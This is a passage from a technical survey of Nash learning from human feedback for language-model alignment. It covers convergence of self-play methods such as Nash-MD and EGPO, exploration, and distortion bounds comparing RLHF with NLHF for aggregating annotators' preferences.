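The policy keeps cycling from A to C to B and back to A because each update responds to an earlier version of the opponent, which has since changed.

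The circle also widens. Let p* be the maximal lottery, which gives all three answers a positive probability and therefore ties with every policy. From the update rule, each round changes the distance KL(p* ‖ π_t) by

log E[exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))] − η/2, with y drawn from π_t.

The average win rate of the policy's own answers is ½. The average of an exponential is larger than the exponential of the average, so this change is positive unless all the answers have the same win rate. A smaller η only slows the widening.

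The average of the policies is much harder to beat. Over the first 20 policies, starting with the uniform one, A has an average probability of 40%, B 16% and C 44%, and no rival wins more than 51.7% of the time against this average. Many classical results guarantee only that the average converges to the equilibrium, which is called average-iterate convergence. For a language model, deploying the average would mean storing every past version and picking one at random for each answer. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, where the final policy is close to the equilibrium.

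The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy and can turn the outward spiral into an inward one. The update becomes

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)).

Whether the policy settles depends on the step size η. For the eleven annotators with τ = 0.01, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that the pull is strong enough to make the policy settle only if η is below about 4. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves last-iterate convergence for a mirror descent method when the step size is chosen carefully. Munos and colleagues point out that another guarantee for the penalised update is weak because the speed it guarantees depends on the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. With 10^470 possible texts, that probability is at most 10^−470.

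### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues avoid this dependence by changing the opponent. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy,

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ),

and then reweights the mixture by each answer's win rate against the mixture itself:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t)).

The penalised update above also starts from m_t, but it uses win rates against π_t. To see why the change helps, write D_t for KL(π* ‖ π_t), the distance from the current policy to the equilibrium. Three inequalities hold:

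KL(π* ‖ m_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + ητ · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)]

D_{t+1} ≤ KL(π* ‖ m_t) − η · [P(π* ≻ m_t) − ½] + 2η²

P(π* ≻ m_t) − ½ ≥ τ · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(m_t ‖ π_ref)]

The first describes the mixing and the second the reweighting. The third holds because m_t, like any other rival, cannot beat π* in the penalised game. When we combine them, the terms with KL(π* ‖ π_ref) and KL(m_t ‖ π_ref) cancel, which leaves

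D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) · D_t + 2η².

If the win rates were measured against π_t, the third inequality would contain KL(π_t ‖ π_ref) and the terms would not cancel.

With a constant step size η, this bound guarantees only that the distance shrinks to about 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues therefore decrease the step size over time, with η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), and obtain D_T ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. The new bound does not depend on the number of answers, but it is loose. For τ = 0.1, it guarantees a distance of 0.01 only after 80,000 updates.

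In the version for neural networks, the policy trains by reinforcement learning against the mixture, and the developer chooses the mixing weight. At a weight of 0 the method is ordinary self-play, and at 1 the opponent is always the reference policy. The mixture can't be normalised over whole texts, so implementations approximate it, for example by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next word. Munos and colleagues also tried a simpler opponent, a network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

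### Responding to the opponent's next move

Another remedy is to respond to the opponent's anticipated next policy. In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) make two updates per round, both starting from π_t. The first is the penalised self-play update, which is used only to produce a trial policy π_{t+½}. The second repeats that update, but with win rates against π_{t+½}.

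Even without a penalty, near the maximal lottery of the eleven annotators and with η = 10, an extragradient update multiplies the distance to the lottery by about 0.87 on average, while a plain update multiplies it by about 1.21. With a penalty, Zhou and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by roughly 1 − ητ. Random errors in the estimated win rates leave this rate unchanged and add only a constant that grows with their variance. To get within ε of the equilibrium of the game without a penalty, the method needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε, while averaging plain updates needs a number proportional to 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that means 100 rounds instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

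Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, dropped the penalty. Their method, optimistic multiplicative weights, uses the last win rates to predict the next ones, so it needs only one new set per round. The policy may oscillate at first, but after this initial phase its distance to a maximal lottery shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round. The number of rounds needed after that phase therefore grows only with log(1/ε).

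That result assumes a maximal lottery that gives every possible answer a positive probability. The eleven annotators' preferences meet this condition, but it fails when there is a Condorcet winner, which gets all the probability, or when everyone prefers some answer to another. Real prompts will rarely meet it, because a language model can always write nonsense that everyone would reject. The bound on the initial phase is also very large. It contains the product n²(1/ε*)⁶, where n is the number of answers and ε* is the smallest probability in the lottery. Since ε* is at most 1/n, this product grows at least as fast as n⁸.

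### How the methods compare

Several other methods use the current policy as the opponent and differ mainly in how they update it. Zhou and colleagues compare their guarantees, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises how they work. SPO, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues used in their colour experiments, treats the win rate as a reward for reinforcement learning. SPPO fits the multiplicative update to estimated win rates. INPO fits the penalised update to pairs of answers, without estimating each answer's win rate. Direct Nash Optimization, which Corby Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, also trains on win rates against the current policy, but with a classification loss similar to DPO's.

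| Method | Opponent | Update | Which policy converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | Reinforcement learning on win rates | Average |
| SPPO | Current policy | Least squares on estimated win rates | Average |
| INPO | Current policy | Least squares on preferred and rejected answers | Last, if the policy stays near the reference policy |
| Online IPO | Current policy | Gradient step on the IPO loss | Last, if the penalty is strong enough |
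| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policy | Reweighting of the mixture | Last |
| EGPO | Policy after a trial step | Second update from the same start | Last |
| Proximal point | Current policy | Self-play with a second, moving reference | Last |

Zhou and colleagues note that nobody has verified INPO's assumption about staying near the reference policy. They also object that most of these methods, in theory, solve a complete optimisation problem each round to find π_{t+1}, but in practice the developer takes only a few gradient steps, and the errors build up over the rounds. EGPO avoids this because each of its updates is a single gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss.

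The step matches the theory only if the developer samples the answers uniformly from everything the model could write. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, show that the gradient of the loss is the desired correction multiplied by a matrix that depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. With uniform sampling, every answer gets its full correction, apart from a common factor. If the answers are sampled from the policy instead, an answer with a probability of one in a million gets only about a millionth of its correction. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call uniform sampling impractical for language models because nearly all uniformly sampled texts would be gibberish.

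### What changes when one network answers every prompt

The theorems so far treat a policy as a table with a separate entry for each answer to each prompt. In a network, changing one parameter changes many entries at once.

This can affect the equilibrium itself. In the earlier example, a policy had to answer two equally common prompts either both briefly or both at length. Short answers won because 80% of annotators preferred them on the first prompt, while only 60% preferred long answers on the second. If the second prompt makes up more than 75% of the training prompts, long answers win instead. A prompt's frequency doesn't matter in a tabular policy, where each prompt has its own equilibrium, but when prompts share parameters, the developer's choice of training prompts helps determine which annotators' preferences the policy follows.

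There may also be no equilibrium, because the proof that one exists relies on being able to mix any two policies. Suppose a network could represent only three policies for the eleven annotators, each favouring A, B or C by giving that answer 90% of the time and the other two 5% each. The A policy beats the B policy 67% of the time, the B policy beats the C policy 67% of the time, and the C policy beats the A policy 52% of the time. Whichever policy a training algorithm settled on, one of the other two would beat it. Real networks are far more flexible, but they cannot represent every mixture exactly.

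Tiapkin and colleagues studied whether a simple method converges when the policy depends on parameters. The policy writes two answers, a judge compares them, and a gradient step, corrected for the KL penalty, makes the winner more likely. Apart from scaling and clipping, online IPO makes the same update on each pair. The loss is no longer convex in the parameters, so convergence is not guaranteed without further assumptions. They assume, among other things, that the gradient becomes small only when the policy is close to its best reply, and that τ · m ≥ G², where m measures how strongly the gradient grows as the policy gets worse and G measures how quickly the policy changes with its parameters.

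Under these assumptions, the last policy converges, up to an error due to the network's limitations. If the penalty is too weak to meet the second condition, training may become unstable for the same reason that the plain updates circled. Every step also changes the opponent, and with a weak penalty the best reply to the new opponent can be far from the best reply to the old one.

Increasing τ would restore stability, but it would also move the equilibrium towards the reference policy. The proximal-point method of Tiapkin and colleagues avoids this trade-off by adding a second penalty for moving away from an anchor policy. Self-play runs for a while with the anchor fixed, and the resulting policy becomes the anchor for the next round. The second penalty stabilises each round without shifting the final target, because once the policy stops moving, it equals its anchor and the penalty is zero.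 Convergence no longer requires a condition on τ, although the assumptions about the network remain. Their practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past parameters as the anchor.

### Answers that the policy never tries

Most of these guarantees assume that the win rates are known. In practice, someone has to learn the win rates by comparing answers, and self-play compares only answers that the policy tends to write.

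Nan and colleagues show how badly this can go. They construct a case in which INPO remains a fixed distance from the equilibrium unless the number of samples is exponential in 1/τ. More precisely, with n samples per round and T rounds, the method fails with probability at least 1 − δ if

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)).

For τ = 0.01, the method could fail half the time even with nine billion samples. For τ = 0.1, the condition excludes almost nothing, so the problem arises only when the penalty is weak. This fits the limit on how much likelier an answer can become. With a weak penalty, an answer that the reference policy almost never gives can dominate at the equilibrium, but the policy has to sample it first.

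Their remedy, Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO), trains a second policy to find rivals that expose poorly explored parts of the game. In each round, the developer samples pairs of answers, one from this explorer and one from an earlier version of the main policy, and estimates each answer's win rate against the current policy. The main policy is then fitted to the mirror descent update using the accumulated data, with an extra term that rewards it for keeping its own recent answers likely, so that exploration does not destabilise it. Nan and colleagues prove that this removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, assuming a finite set of policies that contains the equilibrium and nearly all the mirror descent updates. For language models, they approximate the search for the explorer to reduce computation.

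Deliberate exploration may be unnecessary if annotators' judgements generalise well from one answer to another. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, assume that the win rate between two answers is a function of their known features that can represent cyclic preferences. In each round, they use the equilibrium policy computed from the current estimates. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only with the square of log T, and its bound is proportional to 1/τ instead of exponential. The same result holds for a broad class of penalties besides KL.

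The two results are compatible because Lee and colleagues assume that the available features cover the possibilities well enough for a comparison between two common answers to show how a rare one would do. In the case built by Nan and colleagues, the policy has to encounter the rare answer itself. Language models probably fall somewhere in between, since a preference model can judge many unfamiliar answers reasonably well but may be wrong about one unlike anything in its training data.

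### Changing the opponents or the payoff

MNPO, a method by Wu and colleagues, extends self-play to n policies. Each policy is updated by taking the geometric mean of the others and reweighting each response by its average win rate against them. In practice, the other players are earlier versions of the same policy. Wu and colleagues prove convergence only for the average policy, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T iterations.

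"Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization" (MNPO) argues that a population of opponents represents diverse preferences better than a single opponent. However, if all the players share one preference model, the average win rate against several policies equals the win rate against a single policy that picks one of them at random. With this update, adding opponents can therefore make training smoother but does not change whose preferences count. A second version of MNPO does change this by using different preference models for different opponents, but it has no convergence guarantee.

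Horwitz and colleagues change the payoff because two answers can have the same average win rate even if one does very badly against some rivals. Their risk-sensitive games replace the average over the opponent's answers with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as the average over the worst third. For the eleven annotators and a uniform opponent, A wins 45% in its worst third (against C), while B and C each win 27% in theirs. A leads by more on this measure than on average win rate, so a risk-sensitive policy would favour A more strongly.

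Horwitz and colleagues prove that training a single policy against itself is still enough with such a measure, even though the two players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. This works because adding a constant to every payoff shifts the risk measure by the same constant. The extragradient method converges quickly if τ exceeds a threshold that depends on the risk measure. The basic game guards against bad match-ups between answers, so it does not by itself protect any group of annotators. A developer who knows the groups can apply a similar measure to them.

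### From an urn to decentralised training

Social choice theorists arrived at a similar procedure without neural networks. In *A natural adaptive process for collective decision-making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2024), an urn contains balls labelled with the possible decisions. A random voter draws two balls and picks the one they prefer. The losing ball gets the winner's label, and both go back into the urn. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label. Over many rounds, the share of wins for each decision approximates its probability in a maximal lottery.

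The urn is a noisy form of self-play. If it holds N balls and x(y) is the share labelled y, one draw changes that share on average by (2/N) · x(y) · M(y, x), where M(y, x) is the margin of y against a ball drawn from the urn. Multiplicative weights with a small step size change π(y) in proportion to the same product. The random labels prevent a decision from disappearing permanently. In the self-play example, B's probability fell to about 0.002% before it recovered, and in an urn with a few thousand balls B would probably have lost all its balls.

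*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) replaces the urn with a network that also receives information about the user. The network can therefore learn different lotteries for users with different known characteristics. Each vote is between answers that are still in contention. Heymann tested the method on artificial datasets. The urn's guarantee does not automatically hold for the network, for the same reasons that apply to other methods with shared parameters.

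Because the urn needs only one vote at a time, a population might be able to steer training directly. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues propose doing this with evolution strategies, which train a model without computing gradients. Each worker adds random noise to the model's parameters and scores the altered model. The shared model then moves towards the changes that scored well. If workers can reproduce each other's noise, they need to exchange only the scores. The underlying method, EGGROLL, comes from *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), which made the approach practical for models with billions of parameters by restricting the noise to simple matrices that need little memory.

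The score determines the voting rule. According to Lamerton and colleagues, counting +1 for a preferred answer and −1 for a rejected one gives the Borda rule. They instead use the online IPO loss to aim for the maximal lottery. With the same optimiser, this loss did better than the +1/−1 score in three controlled experiments, which tested cyclic preferences, independence of irrelevant alternatives and convergence on sequences. With a KL penalty, this loss leads to the maximal lottery only in the limit of small τ, where rare answers are also hardest to discover.

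## Does it leave people better off on average than RLHF does?

An NLHF policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. But win rates do not measure how much is at stake for each annotator, which was the problem in the college admissions example. To find out whether people end up better off, we need the average utility over the population, where a person's utility for an answer is a number that measures how much they value it.

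### The same votes can hide different stakes

Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. An annotator with utilities u(y) and u(y′) picks y over y′ with probability

σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))),

where β is the choice sharpness. With β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If the gap is only 0.1, the figure is 62.2%.

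In one population, about 20% of annotators value answer A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The small group almost always votes for A, the large group leans towards B, and the two effects cancel, so A wins exactly half the time. The average utility is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. In a second population, about 20% value only B, at 1, and the other 80% value only A, at 0.1. The win rate is again 50%, but now B has 2.5 times the average utility of A. A developer who sees only win rates cannot tell the two populations apart, even with unlimited data.

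The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the probability of the annotator's choice only four times as far from 50%. If that probability rose linearly with the gap, win rates would measure differences in average utility exactly. Halpern and colleagues point out that any other curve allows pairs of populations like these.

### Measuring the loss

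Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility a training method can lose because of this missing information. They use a measure from voting theory called distortion. Write U(π) for the average utility of a policy π, taken over annotators and over the answers that π gives. The distortion of a method is the largest possible value of

U(π_best) / U(π),

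where π is the policy that the method returns and π_best is the policy with the highest average utility. A distortion of 1 means that the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst population it achieves half of what was possible. The comparison is between policies that stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy, and it assumes unlimited data.

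The older version of this theory assumes that annotators always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. Under that assumption, the Borda rule and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner have infinite distortion, and even the best randomised rule has distortion that grows at least with the square root of the number of answers. Gölz and colleagues get much better results because they assume that annotators sometimes choose the answer they like less. An annotator who picks B only 62% of the time reveals a weak preference, and the average preserves some of that information.

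### How NLHF limits the loss

The proof replaces the logistic curve with two straight lines. Let d be the gap u(y) − u(y′). If d is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(βd) − ½ ≤ βd/4. If d is negative, the curve lies below the straight line that joins its points at d = −1 and d = 0, so σ(βd) − ½ ≤ βℓd, where

ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β.

This ℓ is never larger than ¼, and utilities are never negative, so one inequality covers both cases:

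σ(β · (u(y) − u(y′))) − ½ ≤ β · (u(y)/4 − ℓ · u(y′)).

The right side contains each utility only in multiples, so we can average over all annotators and over the answers of two policies:

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ β · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π′)).

Gölz and colleagues call this the linearisation lemma. It turns a statement about votes into one about average utility.

Let π be the NLHF policy. It wins at least half the time against every permitted rival, and π_best is one of those rivals, even though nobody knows which one. Therefore

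0 ≤ P(π ≻ π_best) − ½ ≤ β · (U(π)/4 − ℓ · U(π_best)).

Rearranging gives U(π_best) / U(π) ≤ 1/(4ℓ), and substituting the definition of ℓ gives the bound

K = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

K is about 1.08 for β = 1, 2.53 for β = 5 and 5.00 for β = 10. Gölz and colleagues suggest a plausible β by supposing that 1% of the time an annotator picks the worst possible answer over the best. That corresponds to β ≈ 4.6 and a bound of K ≈ 2.34.

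The guarantee is better when annotators are less reliable. When β is small, choices are noisy, but the probability of choosing an answer rises almost linearly with its utility advantage, so averages over many annotators show how much better one answer is than another. When β is very large, choices show only which answer each annotator prefers. The bound does not account for the extra comparisons a developer needs to estimate the win rates accurately enough when choices are noisy.

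The guarantee also covers NLHF with a KL penalty, which must achieve at least 1/K of the average utility of any policy no further from the reference policy than its own. This standard is lenient when the penalty is strong, because the trained policy stays close to the reference and is compared only with policies at least as close. Incomplete training weakens the guarantee only slightly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) show in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that if another policy within that distance still beats the trained one 52% of the time, the guaranteed average utility at β = 5 falls by at most 0.016.

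### Why no other rule can promise more

Gölz and colleagues extend the example of two populations with equal win rates to prove that K is the best possible guarantee when each annotator judges only one pair. Suppose there are 100 answers. A small group values one special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. Everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The size of the small group is chosen so that every win rate is exactly 50%.

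Every comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so the data don't show which answer is special. Whatever rule the developer uses, at least one answer gets a probability of 1% or less, and in the worst case this is the special one. With β = 5, the small group makes up about 2.5% of the population and the special answer has 2.53 times the average utility of the others, so the best possible average utility is about 2.5 times what the rule achieves. With more answers and a smaller utility for the large group, this ratio approaches K.

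Brodkey and colleagues show that the limit also holds when the developer chooses each pair based on earlier results. Information about the users that is unrelated to their preferences does not help either.

Two comparisons per annotator can reveal the special answer. In the earlier population with β = 5 and a utility of 0.1 for the large group, suppose an annotator's two choices are independent apart from their shared utilities. An annotator then chooses the special answer over both of two rivals 31% of the time, compared with 25% for any other answer, because its support comes from a few people who nearly always choose it. A rule that uses such patterns could do better than K.

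Neither RLHF nor NLHF can exploit this. Gölz and colleagues prove that K remains the limit for any rule that gives a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to each of the others by majority vote, a probability of at most one divided by the number of answers. They raise the large group's utilities very slightly, so that the special answer narrowly loses every contest. A rule that obeys the condition has to avoid it, although it still has by far the highest average utility. To do better than K, a method must therefore sometimes favour an answer that a majority rejects in every comparison, which few voting theorists would accept without further evidence about the stakes. (Other kinds of question can supply such evidence.)

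### Where RLHF loses more

Without a KL constraint, RLHF gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Call this answer ŷ, and let μ be the distribution from which the developer draws answers for comparison. The proof for NLHF compared the policy directly with the best one. RLHF compares both ŷ and the best answer with μ, so the proof must use the lemma twice.

The Borda winner wins at least half of its comparisons with answers from μ, so by the lemma U(μ) ≤ K · U(ŷ). The best answer has a Borda score no higher than that of ŷ, and applying the lemma to both scores gives

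U(y_best) ≤ K · U(ŷ) + (K − 1) · U(μ).

Substituting the first inequality into this one gives U(y_best) ≤ K² · U(ŷ). The distortion of RLHF is therefore at most K², which grows with the square of β. Gölz and colleagues also prove a lower bound that approaches β for large β, about twice the value for NLHF. DPO has the same ideal policy, so the same bounds apply to it.

| β | Share who pick the best possible answer over the worst | NLHF, worst case | RLHF, worst case at least | RLHF, worst case at most |
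|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.00 |

The population used to prove the lower bound shows how RLHF goes wrong. A few annotators care a great deal about answer A, answer B or both, while everyone else cares slightly about C and not at all about the others. A ties with B, C narrowly beats B, and A narrowly beats C. If nearly all the comparisons involve B, C gets the highest Borda score, because it is the only answer with any lead over B. With β = 5 and suitable numbers, A has 3.4 times the average utility of C. NLHF never gives C here, because any policy that sometimes gave C would lose to one that always gives A.

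### A constraint can make the loss much larger

With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. The proof uses three answers and is easier to follow with numbers for β = 5.

| | Utility for 97% of annotators | Utility for 3% of annotators | Average utility | Share of answers in the comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 0.5% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.5% |
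| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | 99% |

In a direct comparison, A beats B 71% of the time. But A and B are rarely compared in the data, so their fitted rewards depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. The large group nearly always chooses C over either of them. The logistic curve is almost flat for options that far apart, so the large group's preference for A over B raises A's win rate against C by only about one percentage point. The small group nearly always chooses B over C, but chooses A over C only about half the time. Across both groups, B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C and A wins 3.2%, so the fitted reward ranks B above A.

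This does no harm if the policy is free to give C, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B almost half the probability each and C practically none. With a KL limit of around log 2 ≈ 0.69, the policy can move nearly all its probability to A or to B, but can't raise C to a noticeable level. RLHF then chooses B, which gives an average utility lower than A's by a factor of 6.5. NLHF chooses A because it uses the direct win rate, and A beats B 71% of the time.

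At β = 10, we can build a similar case in which the large group values A at 0.1 and only two annotators in 10,000 care about B, which makes the factor 500. The factor grows so quickly because the small group needed to put B ahead shrinks exponentially with β, while A's utility for the large group shrinks only in proportion to 1/β.

### The reply: where did the comparisons come from?

In this example, the comparison data consist almost entirely of an answer that the reference policy practically never gives. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, argue that this mismatch causes the exponential loss, rather than RLHF itself. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) They study RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards. They measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under μ to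 its probability under the reference policy. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty, the distortion is proportional to β · B, apart from logarithmic factors. If μ and the reference policy are the same, it is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant.

If this bound holds, the loss can grow exponentially with β only if the parameter B does too, and the example requires a mismatch of that order between the reference policy and the data. Option C's fitted reward is about 3.3 higher than option B's, but option B leads option A by only 0.05. If the KL penalty is weak enough for RLHF to turn that lead into a clear preference for option B, it also multiplies the probability of option C by an enormous factor. For option B to get 90% of the probability, the reference policy would have to give option C less than about 10^−67, although option C makes up 99%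 of the data. The natural logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities is about 155.

The size of the mismatch depends on how the developer collected the comparisons. There is no mismatch when annotators judge pairs sampled from the reference policy itself. It may be large when the developer reuses a public dataset written by other models, or keeps old comparisons while replacing the reference policy with a newer model. The developer can compute the probability that both models assign to any given text, and so can measure the ratio on sampled answers. But B has to hold for every possible answer, and a sample will usually miss the most extreme ones.

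Ratios also compound over a text. If the model that wrote the data gives each word of a 100-word answer a probability 10% higher than the reference policy does, it makes the whole answer about 14,000 times as likely, and the logarithm of that ratio is 9.5. With β = 5, a bound proportional to 5 × 9.5 guarantees very little. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but two models that differ only modestly at each word can give whole answers very different probabilities. The real effect may be smaller, because many of these answers are rewordings of one another and annotators would judge them alike.

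### What is left of the advantage

With matched data, the guarantees for RLHF and NLHF differ only by a constant factor. For ordinary RLHF, that factor tends to 2 or more as β grows, because RLHF's lower bound of nearly β holds even with matched data. At β = 5 the factor is at least 1.4, and at β = 1 the two methods are almost equal. A developer who draws fresh pairs from the reference policy therefore has little reason to switch to NLHF just to improve average utility.

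NLHF has a clearer advantage when the developer does not control where the comparisons came from, because its bound is the same for every μ. The bound also holds when the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, for example because the developer matches answers of similar quality. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then unbounded for every β. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, whose leaderboard used a Bradley–Terry fit while the website showed new and highly ranked models more often than others.

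But NLHF needs accurate win rates, and a mismatch makes these harder to get. In the three-answer example, only one comparison in 20,000 is between A and B, so a dataset of 33,000 comparisons would contain one or two. The finite-sample version of the bound requires the number of comparisons to be large relative to 1/p², where p is the probability of the rarest answer in the data. For 1,000 equally common answers to a single prompt, that means well over a million comparisons. In practice a preference model has to fill the gaps by generalising from other answers and prompts, and the theorem does not cover its mistakes. Unlike the RLHF error that NLHF avoids, errors in the win rates can be fixed with more data of the same kind, but collecting enough may not be feasible.

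### The worst case and the typical case

A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. For Liu and colleagues' five annotators, split two against three, RLHF with a very weak penalty gives y₁, and a policy trained on win rates, as in NLHF, gives y₃. Suppose that the smaller group values y₁, y₂ and y₃ at 1, 0.5 and 0, that the larger group values them at 0.9, 0 and 1, and that annotators almost always choose the response they value more (β = 50). The average utility is 0.94 for y₁ and 0.60 for y₃, so RLHF gives the better result. If the larger group values y₁ at only 0.1, the average for y₁ drops to 0.46 and NLHF does better.

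In the first version, the two methods disagree only because people pick the response they prefer so consistently, even when the preference is slight. For β below about 16, members of the larger group, who only slightly prefer y₃, pick y₁ over it often enough that y₁ wins the overall vote, and both methods choose y₁.

The worst cases also require a particular kind of disagreement, in which a few people care a lot and many care a little. Brodkey and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for populations that mostly agree. Let R be the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite answer, minus the average utility of the best single policy. An NLHF policy then loses at most (K − 1) · R. If those two averages are 0.95 and 0.90, the loss at β = 5 is at most 0.077, which corresponds to a distortion of 1.09 instead of 2.53.

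The bound is also lower when little is at stake. If nobody values any answer to a prompt at more than 0.2, the utilities cover only a fifth of the scale, so the bound for β = 5 drops to 1.08, the same as for β = 1.

Brodkey and colleagues studied distortion using people's real ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility directly. They calculated distortion separately for several overlapping groups, comparing what each group received with the best fixed policy for that group. For the group that did worst, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28, and a method that uses group membership reduced this to 1.08. The loss from NLHF was modest even for that group, though choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible answers to a prompt.

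### Adding structure to the utilities

Stronger assumptions about utilities can make the problem easier. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Average utility is then a weighted sum of the same features, with each weight averaged over the population. A developer who knew everyone's weights could maximise average utility by solving a linear optimisation problem.

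Pooled comparisons do not generally reveal the average weights, because the logistic curve still understates strong preferences. But according to *The Sign Estimator* (2025), the developer needs only the direction of the average weight vector in the linear model, because changing its length has the same effect as changing the KL penalty. Without the linear structure, a correct ranking of the answers by average utility is enough only if there is no KL penalty. For example, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 rank three answers in the same order as rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, but with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.2, the first set gives the top answer 62% of the probability and the second gives it 98%.

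Assuming that utilities are linear does not by itself remove the limit K. If every answer has its own feature, any set of utilities is linear, so the population with 100 answers is still possible. The assumption helps only when there are few features compared with answers, because annotators' opinions of one answer then carry information about other answers.

Metric models instead place people and answers in a common space, where an answer is worse for a person the further away it is. Many natural voting rules then have distortion below a fixed constant, however many answers there are. According to Gölz and colleagues, Goyal and Sarmasarkar showed in 2025 that Bradley–Terry choices can reduce the distortion further for some rules. Gölz and colleagues object that the geometry rules out ordinary disagreements. If one person likes both x and y, the two answers must be close together, so anyone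 else who likes x must also like y. But one reader may enjoy both a joke and a careful explanation, while another wants only the explanation.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The proofs treat one prompt at a time, as if the policy could choose its answers to each prompt independently. For NLHF, the linearisation lemma still holds after averaging over prompts, so the bound K applies to any policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy the network can represent. But a network with shared parameters may not have such a policy.

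A more serious problem is that choices depend only on differences between utilities, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. In the first population of this section, A had an average utility of 0.20 and B 0.08, a ratio of 2.5. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for every answer would change nobody's choices, but it would lower the ratio to 1.11. A distortion of 2.53 therefore means a loss of about 60% only if we set the utility of the worst possible answer to zero.

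The model also assumes that β is the same for everyone, so it measures how much people care by how consistently they choose. With β = 5, picking one answer 99% of the time implies a utility gap of 0.92, and picking it 62% of the time implies a gap of 0.10. But the second annotator may care just as much and be tired, or may have overlooked an error in the other answer. The first annotator would then count for about nine times as much as the second, even though they have the same stakes.

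Adding up people's utilities needs a justification, even if the utilities are accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues rely on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a society's preferences over uncertain prospects satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so giving everyone equal weight is a further decision. *The Sign Estimator* adds that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people compare lotteries, while the utilities in these models describe how people choose between definite answers. Both kinds of utility may be consistent with someone's choices between pairs of answers without being the same.

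## What should annotators be asked, and will they answer truthfully?

The limit K applies only if each annotator judges a single pair of answers. A developer who asks each annotator for more, such as a second comparison or the best of three answers, can learn things about a population that one comparison per annotator would not reveal, however many annotators took part. But annotators who care about the result may have reason to misstate their preferences, and the more a rule relies on how strongly they feel, the more they can gain by exaggerating.

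### Indifference and conflict can look the same

Suppose everyone in one population is indifferent between answers y and y′. In another, half strongly prefer y and half strongly prefer y′. If each person compares the two answers once, the win rate is 50% in both populations, however many people take part.

Asking each person to make two comparisons can tell the populations apart. If a person's two choices are independent given their utilities, and β = 5, someone with a utility gap of 1 makes the same choice both times 98.7% of the time, while an indifferent person does so half the time. A sample of twenty people would be enough to show the difference. In practice people remember what they chose, so the second question would have to use a closely related pair, such as the same two positions in response to a reworded prompt.

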